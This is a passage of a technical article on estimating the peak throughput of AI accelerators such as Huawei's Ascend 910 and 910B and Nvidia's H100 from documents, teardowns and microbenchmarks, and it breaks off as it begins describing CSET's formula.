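# Establishing the peak specifications of AI accelerators without complete public datasheets

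## What a peak specification is and how it can be inferred

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for neural network arithmetic, which is mostly multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers). Its peak specification, or peak throughput, is the number of operations per second it could perform if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time. Makers give it in TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second) or, for integer arithmetic, in TOPS (trillions of operations per second). Buyers use it to compare chips, and US export rules depend on it. Nvidia and AMD publish the figure in datasheets. Huawei, whose Ascend series is the best-known Chinese line of accelerators, has often published it incompletely or changed how it counts operations, so outsiders calculate it themselves. The calculation is short, and nearly all the difficulty lies in finding the numbers that go into it.

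### The formula

A die is one piece of silicon. A package is the finished chip that a server maker mounts on a board, and it may hold several dies and stacks of memory. The first Ascend 910, from 2019, is a useful example because its designers described it at the Hot Chips conference that year. *DaVinci* (Liao, Tu and colleagues, 2019) lists eight dies in the package: a compute die of 456 mm², an input-output die of 168 mm², four memory stacks, and two blank dies that only keep the assembly mechanically even.

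The compute die has 32 identical cores. Each core has a matrix unit, which multiplies small blocks of numbers and supplies most of the peak (Huawei calls it the Cube, and Nvidia calls it the Tensor Core). Each core also has a vector unit, which handles element-by-element arithmetic such as adding two lists. A clock signal synchronizes these circuits, and the clock rate is the number of cycles per second, usually given in gigahertz (billions of cycles per second).

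The basic step in multiplying matrices is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. It normally counts as two operations. University courses use this convention (for instance, UT Austin's *Unit 1.5.3 Counting flops*), and so does Nvidia. In the thread *A100* on Nvidia's developer forum, someone asked whether that chip's 312 TFLOPS meant 312 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, and was told that it instead meant 156 trillion multiplications plus 156 trillion additions.

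With these terms the formula is:

**peak throughput = active cores × operations per core per cycle × clock rate**

The Cube in the Ascend 910 multiplies one 16×16 block of numbers by another in a single cycle. The result has 256 entries, and each is a sum of 16 products, so the unit performs 16×16×16 = 4,096 multiply-accumulates, or 8,192 operations. Liao and colleagues list that per-cycle figure but no clock rate for the cores. TechInsights, a semiconductor analysis firm, puts the clock at 1.0 GHz. Then:

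32 cores × 8,192 operations per cycle × 1.0 billion cycles per second ≈ 262 TFLOPS

Huawei advertised 256 TFLOPS for the Ascend 910, whereas the formula gives about 262 at 1.0 GHz. Rounding is the most likely reason for the gap, since Liao and colleagues list each core at 8 TFLOPS where the exact product is 8.192, and 32 × 8 is 256. The smaller Ascend 310 fits the same pattern. It has two such cores, which TechInsights says run at 0.5 GHz, so the formula gives 8.19 TFLOPS, and Huawei advertised 8. The 910's cores may instead run at about 977 MHz, which would give 256 exactly. TechInsights does not explain where its 1.0 GHz figure comes from, and if its analysts derived it from the advertised peak, using it to check that peak is partly circular. Either way, a specification worked out from a round vendor figure may be off by two or three per cent.

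The same slides give a clock rate of 2 GHz, but it applies to the on-chip network that connects the cores. Using it in the formula would give an incorrect peak of 524 TFLOPS.

### Choices that change the figure but not the silicon

Every peak specification applies to a particular precision, the number format used in the calculation. FP16 and BF16 are both 16-bit floating-point formats; BF16 covers a wider range of magnitudes with fewer significant digits. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format, and INT8 is an 8-bit integer format. The smallest format that matters here is MXFP4, which uses one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit per number, with a scale factor shared by each block of 32 numbers (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025, *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*). Narrower numbers need smaller multipliers and less wiring, so a chip can usually perform more operations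 on them per cycle. The Cube performs 8,192 multiply-accumulates per cycle in INT8, twice its FP16 rate, and Huawei accordingly advertised the 910 at 512 TOPS in INT8.

The doubling occurs only where the designers built circuits for it. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), which describes a Huawei server system, lists FP16, BF16 and INT8 for the later Ascend 910C but no native FP8. An "FP8 peak" for that chip would therefore be a mislabelled INT8 figure.

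Sparsity can also double a figure. A dense peak assumes that the chip processes every value. Some chips can skip zeros that fall in a fixed pattern, typically two in every group of four values, and their makers claim a sparse peak twice as high. The reference page *peak FLOPS* points out that the hardware does no extra arithmetic; it gets through the same matrix in half the time because half the products are zero. AMD's MI300X has a dense FP16 peak of 1,307 TFLOPS and a sparse peak of 2,615. Vendors remove the doubling when it suits a comparison. In the footnotes to *Supercharging AI and HPC*, AMD halves Nvidia's sparse figures to compare dense peaks. A figure not labelled dense or sparse may be wrong by a factor of two, which is a larger discrepancy than in most disputes over Huawei's chips.

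A chip's peak specification depends on which clock rate is used, and a modern chip has several. The base clock is the rate its maker guarantees under load, and the boost clock is the highest it reaches when power and temperature allow. *peak FLOPS* gives three rates for Nvidia's A100: 1,095 MHz base, 1,410 MHz peak, and 1,305 MHz sustained at its power limit during Linpack, the benchmark used to rank supercomputers. The advertised 312 TFLOPS is calculated at 1,410 MHz. The peak would be 289 TFLOPS at the sustained clock and 242 TFLOPS at the base clock. AMD also calculates its peaks at the boost clock (2,100 MHz for the MI325X), but warns in *System Speed-of-Light*, a guide to its profiling software, that peaks calculated this way may be unrealistic for some workloads.

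A maker can also calculate the peak from the matrix units alone or include the vector units. On the first Ascend 910, each vector unit performs 256 operations per cycle against the Cube matrix unit's 8,192, so including the vector units raises the calculated peak from 262 to 270 TFLOPS. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Huawei excluded them for that chip but included them for its successor, the Ascend 910B. The argument for including them is that they can run in parallel with the matrix units, but a program reaches the combined peak only if it has useful work for both at every moment, and a matrix multiplication alone does not keep both busy.

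When a package has more than one compute die, "the chip" can mean one die or the whole package. The Ascend 910C has two identical compute dies with 24 matrix cores each, so its peak per die is half its peak per package, and both figures appear under the same product name. Counting dies is not enough to resolve the ambiguity, because some dies may do other work. Only one of the eight dies in the first Ascend 910 does the neural-network arithmetic.

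Finally, makers often sell one design in several bins, versions with different numbers of working cores and different clock rates. Manufacturing defects leave some cores unusable, and a maker can switch those off and sell the rest of the chip. CSET found five models of the first Ascend 910, with 30 to 32 active cores, and at least four of the 910B, with 20 to 25. At the same clock rate, having two fewer cores would lower the peak in the worked example from 262 TFLOPS to 246. Western chips vary in the same way. The best-known version of Nvidia's H100 has a dense BF16 peak of 989 TFLOPS, while the plug-in card has an FP16 peak of 756. The H100 runs both formats at the same rate, so the difference comes from the version, and a peak figure for the H100 is incomplete without it.

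### Peak and measured throughput

No real program reaches the peak for long, because memory supplies numbers more slowly than the circuits can process them. Liao and colleagues estimated that an execution engine of 512 TOPS would need 2,048 terabytes of data per second, while the memory stacks beside the compute die supply about one terabyte per second. The chip reduces this demand by holding each number close to the matrix unit and using it many times, which works only for some shapes of calculation. *Ascend to Science* (2026), a study of these chips in scientific computing, describes the same limit in the Cube, whose throughput is very high only when the work comes in regular blocks with a lot of arithmetic per number fetched.

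Utilisation is the ratio of measured to peak throughput. AMD now uses two measured figures alongside the peak. On the company's engineering blog, Masters (*Posts by Evan Masters*) defines the first as the highest sustained rate a GPU reaches in a search across many matrix sizes, and the second as the typical rate over a representative set of sizes that the testers fix in advance. Both depend on software as well as hardware, so they can rise after the chip has left the factory. The peak stays the same unless the maker changes the clock, the number of active cores or the method of counting.

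Utilisation is measured throughput divided by peak throughput, so it depends on how the peak is calculated. According to *peak FLOPS*, the supercomputer maker HPE/Cray used to calculate peaks from the base clock, which made its machines look more efficient. Suppose an A100 achieves 230 TFLOPS. That is 74% of its 312 TFLOPS peak at boost clock, but 95% of its 242 TFLOPS peak at base clock. An analyst who divides a measurement by a published utilisation to infer an unpublished peak therefore gets whichever peak the original testers used, which may not be the one the maker would advertise.

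### Why some makers publish little

In 2019 Huawei disclosed the 910's die areas, its floor plan and the dimensions of its matrix unit. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on metering computing power, finds no chip-level specification from Huawei for the 910B, only version identifiers in its software. According to CSET, US sanctions stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making Huawei's processors in 2020, after the 910 and before the 910B, and Huawei moved production to SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer with scarce capacity for advanced chips.

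The sanctions are a reasonable explanation for the silence, but this is an inference. Foreign governments could learn a good deal about Chinese manufacturing from a full specification. CSET interpreted the drop in active cores, from as many as 32 to at most 25, as a sign of poor yields (few flawless chips per wafer) or limited capacity at SMIC. Huawei clearly has an interest in not making such deductions easier, and its suppliers have an interest in not attracting attention.

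Companies that are not under sanctions keep specifications secret too. When *Survey of Machine Learning Accelerators* (2020) appeared, the American company Cerebras had released no clock rate, numerical precision or performance figure for its wafer-sized processor. Ordinary commercial caution explains some of this secrecy, and probably some of Huawei's.

A specification that is missing from datasheets may still have been published elsewhere. CSET found core counts, clock rates and performance figures for most of the 910B models scattered across technical documentation, though no datasheet listed them.

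### Five kinds of evidence

**Technical documents and software files** can provide information about all three terms of the formula. CSET reviewed documentation for the Ascend chips and for more than 20 server products that contain them. Software is useful because a compiler, the program that translates code for a chip, needs details of the chip's hardware. Huawei tells programmers in a manual for its tools that they can find the maximum number of cores in a configuration file, and the manual's example lists 24 matrix cores and 48 vector cores. Source code for Ascend chips on GitCode, a code-hosting site, has separate fields for the clock rates of the matrix and vector units, but the published lines set no real values, so they show only that the two clocks could differ.

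Researchers who just need a number already work this way. *AscendFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on encrypted computing, derives a peak of 295 TFLOPS in FP16 for one 910B model from Huawei's programming manuals, while its figure for the H100 in the same table is copied from Nvidia. Documents can contain mistakes, however. CSET found a clock rate that did not fit the performance stated for the same chip, and could conclude that the clock rate was an error only because it had the other terms to check against.

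A teardown, in which someone opens the package and photographs the silicon, shows how many dies there are and how many cores each has. Tom's Hardware reported on such photographs, which show 32 cores on the original 910 and fewer on the 910B. Photographs don't show the clock rate, and they give only an upper limit on active cores, because cores that the maker has disabled remain visible.

The label "teardown" deserves some suspicion because it can suggest that an estimate came from physically examining a chip when it did not. Drawing on a third-party compilation, *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* attributes a figure of about 400 TFLOPS for the 910B to a "wafer-level teardown" by CSET, but CSET had worked from documents. A reader who saw both the paper and CSET's estimate could easily count the same evidence twice.

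**Microbenchmarks** are small programs that each exercise one hardware unit and as little else as possible. They can measure the product of the three terms. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran write theirs in a language close to the machine's own instructions. To find how long one matrix instruction takes, they chain instructions so that each must wait for the previous one's result. To find throughput, they issue independent instructions so that the matrix unit always has another one ready, then divide the operations completed by the time taken. If the tester also knows the clock rate and the number of cores, dividing the throughput by both gives the operations per core per cycle.

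Such a result is a lower bound on the peak at the clock the chip was running. Waiting, heat and inefficient code all lower the measurement, and nothing can raise it above what the circuits can do, so a measurement above the peak must come from a counting error. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran report 1,515 TFLOPS in FP16 for Nvidia's H200, which has the same published arithmetic peaks as the H100, including 989 TFLOPS for dense FP16. Their figure is almost exactly double the 756 TFLOPS of the H100 plug-in card, so one possible explanation is that dense and sparse figures were mixed up somewhere in the calculation. Their method is sound in principle, but these figures cannot serve as lower bounds.

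**Vendor claims** usually give only the peak figure, not the factors multiplied to produce it. When Huawei first announced the Ascend 910 at 256 teraflops, Techzine complained that the company had not stated the precision, so the figure could not be compared with those for Nvidia's and Google's chips. Later slides showed that it was FP16. Such a claim is still useful as a total that the other evidence must match, provided that its conditions (dense or sparse, die or package) eventually become known.

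**Leaks**, such as internal slides or specifications that reach the press without the maker's consent, can reveal the peak itself or any of the factors used to calculate it. Their provenance is uncertain, and often the only available check is whether the leaked core count, width and clock rate multiply to the leaked peak. A careful forger would make sure they do.

When a term is still missing, analysts have assumed a value for it. *Survey of Machine Learning Accelerators* estimated the peak of Goya, a chip from the Israeli company Habana Labs, from the size of its multiply-accumulate array and a guessed clock of 1.5 GHz. For Cerebras, the survey assumed a 2 GHz clock and one multiply-accumulate per cycle in each of 400,000 cores, which gives 1,600 TFLOPS. The only outside check was talk that the processor exceeded 1,000 TFLOPS. Because the formula multiplies its terms, an error in any one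 of them changes the result by the same proportion. If the true Cerebras clock were 1.5 GHz, for example, the estimate would be a third too high.

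## Nvidia GPUs: testing the methods on chips with published figures

Nvidia documents its GPUs well enough that each method of inferring a peak can be checked against a published figure. The most useful test case is the H100, from Nvidia's Hopper generation. It comes as a module for large servers (SXM) and as a plug-in card (PCIe), with dense FP16 peaks of 989 and 756 TFLOPS respectively.

### Rebuilding the H100's peak from documents

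Nvidia calls the cores of its chips streaming multiprocessors. In its H100 architecture paper, Nvidia lists 132 of them in the SXM version and 114 on the card, each with four Tensor Cores. It gives operations per cycle only as a ratio: an H100 multiprocessor does twice as much matrix arithmetic per cycle as one in the A100, the previous generation.

In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, one contributor used that ratio to calculate the H100's operations per cycle per multiprocessor, starting from the V100. Each V100 multiprocessor has eight Tensor Cores that perform 64 multiply-accumulates per cycle each, or 1,024 operations in total, counting each multiply-accumulate as two. The A100 has four Tensor Cores per multiprocessor at 256 multiply-accumulates each, or 2,048 operations. Doubling that gives 4,096 for the H100.

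The contributor also checked each generation by working backwards to the clock. The A100's 312 TFLOPS, divided by 108 multiprocessors and 2,048 operations, gives 1,410 MHz, exactly its published boost clock. The V100 card's 112 TFLOPS gives 1,367 MHz, also in line with the published clock. An error of a factor of two in the width would have produced an obviously wrong clock in either case. The page *peak FLOPS* has the same width for the H100 (512 multiply-accumulates in each of four Tensor Cores) and a clock of 1.83 GHz, so:

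132 multiprocessors × 4,096 operations per cycle × 1.83 billion cycles per second ≈ 989.4 TFLOPS

Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOPS for FP16, with an asterisk because the figure assumes sparsity. The dense figure is half that, 989.5 TFLOPS. For the PCIe card, multiplying 114 streaming multiprocessors by 4,096 operations per clock cycle and a 1.62 GHz clock gives about 756.4 TFLOPS, which matches the published figure of 756.

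The clock speed is the input most likely to be wrong. The card's board specification lists a maximum boost of 1,755 MHz, but putting that into the formula gives 819 TFLOPS, which is 8% too high. According to the forum thread, a table in the architecture paper gives a separate, lower boost clock of 1,620 MHz for Tensor Core work. The same mistake is possible with the SXM version. Its 16,896 vector units each perform two operations per cycle, so their published FP32 (32-bit) peak of 66.9 TFLOPS implies a clock of 1.98 GHz. At that clock the matrix peak would be 1,070 TFLOPS, again 8% too high. The Tensor Core clock is probably lower because the Tensor Cores draw more power when all of them are busy.

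Before the H100 shipped, Nvidia (2022) announced preliminary peaks of 1,000 TFLOPS for dense FP16 and 60 TFLOPS for FP32. The Chinese edition of its architecture paper listed the boost clock as not yet final. A launch article, *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced*, gave a clock of about 1.78 GHz, also marked as not final. This matches the clock implied by the 60 TFLOPS and the number of vector units. Using it in the matrix formula gives 962 TFLOPS, which is about 3% too low.

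Nvidia later revised the table. TweakTown's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 GPU specs upgraded* reported that FP32 had risen from 60 to 67 TFLOPS, which implied a clock of at least 1,982 MHz, while the FP16 and FP8 figures had fallen slightly. The figures could not have moved in opposite directions if all the circuits shared one clock and the core count stayed the same, so the revision alone showed that the chip had two boost clocks. Analysts can use the same reasoning on any chip whose maker publishes both a vector and a matrix peak.

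An analyst can also estimate the H100's peak without knowing its clock speed. In the announcement, Nvidia broke down the improvement over the A100 into 22% more multiprocessors, twice the work per multiprocessor and "approximately 1.3x" from the clock. Multiplying the A100's 312 TFLOPS by these three factors gives about 990. This is so close to the published figure partly by luck, since any clock ratio from 1.25 to 1.35 would round to 1.3, and those limits give 953 and 1,030 TFLOPS. Still, an analyst with a good A100 datasheet and these rounded ratios would have been within about 4%.

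### What a photograph or a related chip would have suggested

The H100 can also be used to check the teardown method. The full design has 144 multiprocessors, but Nvidia disables some of them in every version it ships. Someone who opened an SXM module, counted 144 and knew the correct clock would calculate 1,079 TFLOPS, 9% too high. On the card, where 30 of the 144 are disabled, the same count would give 956 TFLOPS, 26% too high. The disabled multiprocessors account for the whole error in both cases, and a chip made with poor yields could have a larger share disabled than either version of the H100.

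Borrowing the width from a related chip is riskier. A participant in the forum thread applied the A100's figure of 256 multiply-accumulates per Tensor Core per cycle to the RTX A6000, a workstation card from the same generation. With 84 multiprocessors and a clock of 1.8 GHz, the result was 309.7 TFLOPS, twice Nvidia's figure of 154.8, because the card's Tensor Cores do half as much per cycle as the A100's. Another participant pointed out that rates vary between generations, between data-centre and other chips, and between individual products.

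The same participant pointed out that Nvidia's profiling program, Nsight Compute, has counters for the theoretical peak rate of the Tensor Cores in each number format, per multiprocessor and for the whole GPU. Anyone with access to a chip and its maker's profiler may be able to read the width directly, without guessing it or running a benchmark.

### Server totals and the factor of two

For a chip without a datasheet, analysts often take the specification of a server and divide by the number of chips in it. This can mislead, as it does with Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight H100s. A table in the Chinese edition of the architecture paper lists it at 32 PFLOPS (thousands of TFLOPS) of "GPU Tensor" performance, without giving the precision. Dividing by eight gives 4,000 TFLOPS per chip, four times the dense FP16 peak, because the total is for FP8, which doubles the figure, and for sparse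 matrices, which doubles it again. The same row lists the older DGX A100 at 5 PFLOPS, which is a sparse FP16 figure (8 × 624 TFLOPS). Comparing the two totals gives a 6.4-fold improvement, but FP16 performance improved only 3.2-fold. The English text of the paper gives 16 PFLOPS of sparse FP16 for the DGX H100 and over 32 PFLOPS of sparse FP8 for eight H100s on a server board.

A subtler mistake is to search the datasheet for 989 TFLOPS, the dense FP16 peak, and treat finding it as confirmation. The datasheet lists 989 as the sparse peak for TF32, two rows above the FP16 row, which gives only the sparse peak of 1,979. The dense FP16 and sparse TF32 peaks match because TF32 runs at half the FP16 rate and sparsity doubles the TF32 peak.

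Mistakes of this kind matter most in comparisons between Nvidia and Huawei. One published chart shows the B200 and B300, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, at 4.5 PFLOPS for FP16/BF16 and Huawei's Ascend 910C below 1 PFLOPS. The Nvidia figure assumes sparsity. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives dense BF16 peaks of 2.25 to 2.5 PFLOPS for the B200 and 780 TFLOPS for the 910C. (The article's text mistakenly gives the B200 figure in TFLOPS, but its table is correct.) Even if the chart labels the Nvidia figure as sparse, anyone who compares the bars will conclude that a B200 equals almost six 910Cs, when on dense figures it equals about three. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, also puts each Ascend at one-third of a Blackwell GPU.

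For whole systems the factor of two can reverse the ranking. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 contains 384 Ascend 910Cs, and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 contains 72 Blackwell GPUs:

| System | Calculation | Peak in BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384, dense | 384 × 780 TFLOPS | 300 PFLOPS |
| GB200 NVL72, dense | 72 × 2,500 TFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS |
| GB200 NVL72, sparse | 72 × 5,000 TFLOPS | 360 PFLOPS |

On dense figures, the Huawei system has 1.7 times the peak of the Nvidia one. If the Nvidia figure is sparse and the Huawei figure is dense, Nvidia appears to lead by 20%. The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* also uses the dense ratings, 180 PFLOPS for Nvidia and more than 300 for Huawei. Mixing sparse and dense figures also distorts comparisons in H100-equivalents. A 910C at 780 TFLOPS counts as 0.79 of an H100 on the H100's dense figure, but as 0.39 on its sparse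 figure of 1,979.

The formula can help catch an unlabelled sparse figure. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran list 148 multiprocessors for the B200. If each does 8,192 operations per cycle, twice as many as one in the H100, a dense peak of 2,250 TFLOPS would need a clock of 1.86 GHz, very close to the H100's, while 4,500 TFLOPS would need 3.71 GHz, almost twice the H100's highest clock. An analyst should therefore suspect that the 4,500 figure is sparse, although this is not proof, since Nvidia could in principle have quadrupled the operations per cycle instead of doubling them.

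### Measuring the chips

A microbenchmark tests whether someone with a chip but no datasheet could work out its peak. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis*, timed individual matrix instructions on an Nvidia A100 card, an RTX 4090 (a consumer graphics card) and an H800 card (a version of the H100 for the Chinese market). The H800 card has 114 multiprocessors and a maximum clock of 1,755 MHz, the same as the H100 card. The study extends the same team's conference paper, *Benchmarking and Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture* (2024), so the two count as one source of evidence.

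On the A100, Luo and colleagues measured more than 95% of the published peak, or at least 296 of 312 TFLOPS. The RTX 4090 exceeded its official peak. A counting error could explain this, but the card more likely ran faster than the 2,520 MHz boost clock that Nvidia uses to calculate the figure. This can happen whenever a maker calculates the peak at a conservative clock speed, so testers need to record the actual clock speed during the run.

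With the instructions used for the A100, the H800 reached on average only 62.9% of its peak. Those older instructions make a group of threads wait for each matrix multiplication. Hopper added the wgmma instructions, which four such groups issue together and which run in the background while the threads do other work. The team found that Hopper's Tensor Cores reach full speed only with wgmma. FP8 throughput is then nearly double FP16 throughput, as the published peaks suggest. A tester who did not know about wgmma would have underestimated the chip's peak by more than a third, and the measurements alone would not have revealed the mistake.

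Even this poor result is useful, because a measurement is a lower bound and the width of a matrix unit is usually a power of two. If the H800 card has the H100 card's peak of 756 TFLOPS, then 62.9% is about 476 TFLOPS. Dividing by 114 multiprocessors and 1.62 GHz gives 2,576 operations per cycle. The true width must be at least that, so the smallest possible power of two is 4,096, which is correct. An analyst could then calculate the peak from the width, the number of multiprocessors and the clock. This works only if the measurement is more than half of the peak. Otherwise, rounding up gives a width that is too small by a factor of two or more.

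Blackwell changed the instructions again. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran describe a new family of instructions in which a single thread starts each matrix multiplication, and the results accumulate in a dedicated 256-kilobyte memory beside the Tensor Cores instead of in the threads' registers. In their tests, this memory was most efficient with blocks of 64×64 numbers. Blocks smaller than 32×32 left part of its connection idle, and blocks larger than 128×128 could need several transfers. A poor block size, like the wrong instruction, can therefore keep a benchmark from reaching the peak. The B200 posed no ambiguity between die and package, because software treats its two dies as a single device.

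Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran also trained two neural networks on the B200 and on the H200, a Hopper chip with the same arithmetic peaks as the H100. The B200 was 1.85 times as fast on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and 1.55 times as fast on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Multiplying the H200's known FP16 peak by these speed-ups gives 1,830 and 1,533 TFLOPS for the B200, which are 19% and 32% below the lower of its published dense figures. Training speed also depends on memory, software and steps that the matrix units do not perform, so a faster chip spends a smaller part of its time on matrix arithmetic. This method will usually underestimate the peak when the new chip's arithmetic has improved more than the rest of the system, but it could overestimate the peak of a chip with unusually fast memory.

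### Power limits and input data

A chip uses energy each time a circuit switches between 0 and 1, so its power draw depends on how many circuits switch per cycle and how many cycles it runs per second. Power draw also rises with the square of the voltage. Higher clock speeds generally need higher voltages, so the last few per cent of clock speed take disproportionately more power. When the draw reaches the chip's power limit, a controller lowers the clock speed to keep the draw within that limit, which is why the A100 ran 7% below its peak clock in Linpack.

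The power limit can differ between versions of a chip and between installations of the same version. Nvidia's datasheet lists the SXM version of the H100 at up to 700 watts and describes the limit as configurable, so an operator short of electricity or cooling can set a lower one, but the published peak stays the same. The card version of the H100 has a limit of 350 watts. Nvidia stated in the architecture paper that the card delivered 65% of the SXM version's performance on ten leading applications at half the power, whereas the card's preliminary peaks in the same paper were 80% of the SXM version's. Power explains only part of that gap, because the card's memory is also slower, at 2 terabytes per second against 3.35 for the SXM version in the datasheet.

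More surprisingly, the numbers in the matrices affect the speed. Luo and colleagues found lower throughput when they filled the matrices with random data. The chip performs the same operations whatever the values are, but random numbers make many more bits flip from one cycle to the next than constant ones do. With matrices full of zeros hardly anything switches in the multipliers, the chip stays below its power limit, and the clock stays high. (This is separate from sparsity: an ordinary dense multiplication by zero still takes its full place in the schedule.)

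Inputs of zeros or constants suit a tester trying to reconstruct a missing specification, because they bring the measured throughput closer to the peak. Random data is closer to real work, so it is better for estimating how much training a cluster could do. Two testers could therefore report different throughputs for the same chip just because they used different input data. For Nvidia and Huawei chips alike, it is hard to work out the peak from a published measurement that doesn't describe its input data or power limit.

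### Early figures and the H20

Inference from related chips gives only loose limits when a maker has deliberately reduced a chip's performance. IFP, a US think tank, describes Nvidia's H20 as a downgraded Hopper chip designed to comply with export thresholds. Its peak can't be worked out from the Hopper design alone, because Nvidia could have reduced the number of active multiprocessors, the operations per cycle, the clock, or all three. The H100 gives an upper limit of 989 TFLOPS and the export threshold gives a lower upper limit, but how far the H20 falls below them can't be determined from either. The Next Platform judged the H20 "not very good for much" and the H800 much more useful, which ranks the two chips but gives no peak for either.

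For such a chip, a leaked specification can be the only early source of a number, but even a genuine leak may be out of date by the time the product ships. An accurate leak of Nvidia's preliminary H100 figures in spring 2022 would have listed the SXM version at 1,000 TFLOPS in dense FP16, 1% above the final figure, and the card at 800, 6% above. Its FP32 figure for the SXM version would have been 10% too low. A difference of a few per cent between a leak and the final datasheet is therefore weak evidence that someone made the leak up.

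### Size of the errors

The errors in these tests range from under 0.1% to a factor of four. Mistakes about the clock or the number of active cores caused errors of 3% to 26%. All errors of a factor of two or more came from missing labels or from using another chip's width. Errors are relative to the published dense FP16 peak unless the table lists another format.

| Method | Chip | Error |
|---|---|---|
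| Formula with the Tensor Core clock | H100, both versions | under 0.1% |
| Formula with the maximum clock | H100, both versions | 8% too high |
| Formula with the clock reported at launch | H100 SXM | 3% too low |
| Ratios to the previous generation | H100 SXM | under 1%, or up to 4% with rounding |
| Counting all cores on the die | H100 SXM; H100 card | 9% too high; 26% too high |
| Width borrowed from a related chip | RTX A6000 | twice the true figure |
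| Preliminary figures from the maker | H100 SXM; H100 card | 1% too high; 6% too high |
| Preliminary FP32 figure from the maker | H100 SXM | 10% too low |
| Sparse figure read as dense | H100, B200 | twice the true figure |
| Unlabelled server total divided by number of chips | H100 SXM | four times the true figure |
| Microbenchmark with suitable instructions | A100 | less than 5% too low |
| Microbenchmark with older instructions | H800 card | 37% too low on average |
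| Training speed-up over a known chip | B200 | 19% to 32% too low |

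## Ascend 910 and 910B: peak figures rebuilt from technical documents

Huawei's documents are harder to use than Nvidia's because they sometimes conflict. The first Ascend 910 was advertised at 256 TFLOPS, which fits 32 cores at about 1.0 GHz, but Huawei also sold products with the same processor name at 280 and 320 TFLOPS.

### Three peaks for the first Ascend 910

Huawei's *Atlas AI Computing Solution*, a product brochure from 2020, lists two versions of the Atlas 300T plug-in training card. The standard card has an FP16 peak of 256 TFLOPS and the Pro has 280. Huawei's *Atlas 800 Training Server*, a datasheet for a machine with eight Ascend 910s, lists three FP16 totals: 2.56, 2.24 and 2 PFLOPS. Dividing by eight gives 320, 280 and 250 TFLOPS per chip. The true figure for the slowest version is probably 256, because eight chips at 256 TFLOPS make 2.048 PFLOPS, which rounds to 2. The largest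 total is exactly ten times 256 TFLOPS, so a reader who knows only the advertised chip figure might wrongly conclude that the server holds ten chips.

The likeliest explanation for the three figures is that they belong to different bins. Dividing each peak by the matrix unit's 8,192 operations per cycle and by the core count gives the clock:

| Peak per chip | Product | Active cores | Implied clock |
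|---|---|---|---|
| 256 TFLOPS | Atlas 300T | 32 | 0.98 GHz |
| 280 TFLOPS | Atlas 300T Pro | 30 | 1.14 GHz |
| 320 TFLOPS | Atlas 800, fastest version | 32 (assumption) | 1.22 GHz |

Huawei's documents give different core counts for the Pro card. The brochure lists 32 cores beside the 280 TFLOPS figure, but the *Atlas 300T Pro Training Card User Guide (Model 9000) 06* (2024) lists 30. The guide covers only the Pro, whereas the brochure page covers both cards, so 30 is more likely. If the Pro has 30 cores, a faster clock more than makes up for the two missing cores. If it has 32, the clock is 1.07 GHz.

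The server datasheet doesn't list a core count for the 320 TFLOPS version. CSET also reports 320 TFLOPS for the fastest first-generation chip, and 30 to 32 active cores for chips of that generation. With that many cores, the 320 TFLOPS version would need a clock between 1.22 and 1.30 GHz.

A measurement supports the matrix unit's width of 8,192 operations per core per cycle, the figure in the designers' slides. *SGEMM-cube* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) approximated 32-bit matrix multiplication by combining three FP16 multiplications on the 910A, a slower first-generation chip. It reached 65.3 TFLOPS of 32-bit work, so the chip was performing about 196 TFLOPS of FP16 work, or 77% of 256 TFLOPS. Spread over 32 cores at 1.0 GHz, that is about 6,120 operations per core per cycle, and the next power of two is 8,192. Assuming 30 cores or a clock of 1.22 GHz gives the same result, so the measurement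 confirms the width but doesn't show which bin the chip came from.

The choice of bin greatly affects comparisons between generations. The fastest second-generation chip has a stated peak of 400 TFLOPS, which is 56% more than the first generation's 256 TFLOPS bin but only 25% more than its 320 TFLOPS bin.

### "910 B" and "910B"

Huawei's names make it easy to pick the wrong chip. CSET lists five models of the first generation: Ascend 910 A, 910 A Pro, 910 A Premium, 910 B and 910 B Pro. (Huawei puts the letter last, as in "910 Pro A", but CSET moved it to keep related models together.) The second generation is the Ascend 910B, with models 910B1 to 910B4. "910 B" with a space is a 2019 chip that TSMC made, while "910B" is a successor that SMIC makes. A careless translation or a search engine can remove the space.

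A document's date can help show which chip it describes. The 910B first appeared in documentation in October 2022, and CSET thinks Huawei is unlikely to have marketed it to outsiders before early 2023. A March 2022 document for the Zhaohan RA5900-A server lists the 910 A, 910 B and 910 B Pro as options, so all three must be first-generation chips.

The peak alone may not identify the generation, because the first-generation Atlas 300T Pro and the 910B4 both have a peak of 280 TFLOPS and 32 gigabytes of memory. Core count and memory bandwidth distinguish them. The older chip has about 30 active cores and a bandwidth of 1,228 gigabytes per second, while the 910B4 has 20 cores and 800 gigabytes per second.

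Huawei's engineers have also published a confusing figure. *HIVM* (Tarasov, Trachino and colleagues, 2026), a slide presentation about Huawei's compiler, lists 256 TFLOPS for the "910A" of 2019 and 320 TFLOPS for a "910" of 2022. The 2022 date points to the 910B, but 320 TFLOPS is the peak of the fastest first-generation chip, and no known Huawei figure for a 910B model matches it. The presenters may have reused the older number or rounded up the 910B3's 313 TFLOPS. Either way, a reader with only these slides would put the best chip of 2022 a fifth below its stated peak.

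### CSET's formula

The fullest attempt to sort out the two generations comes from CSET, which was tracking more than 180 AI chip products from over 30 Chinese organisations. From the chip and server documentation, its analysts collected core counts, clock rates and, for most models, a peak reported by Huawei. They then calculated the peak of each chip themselves:

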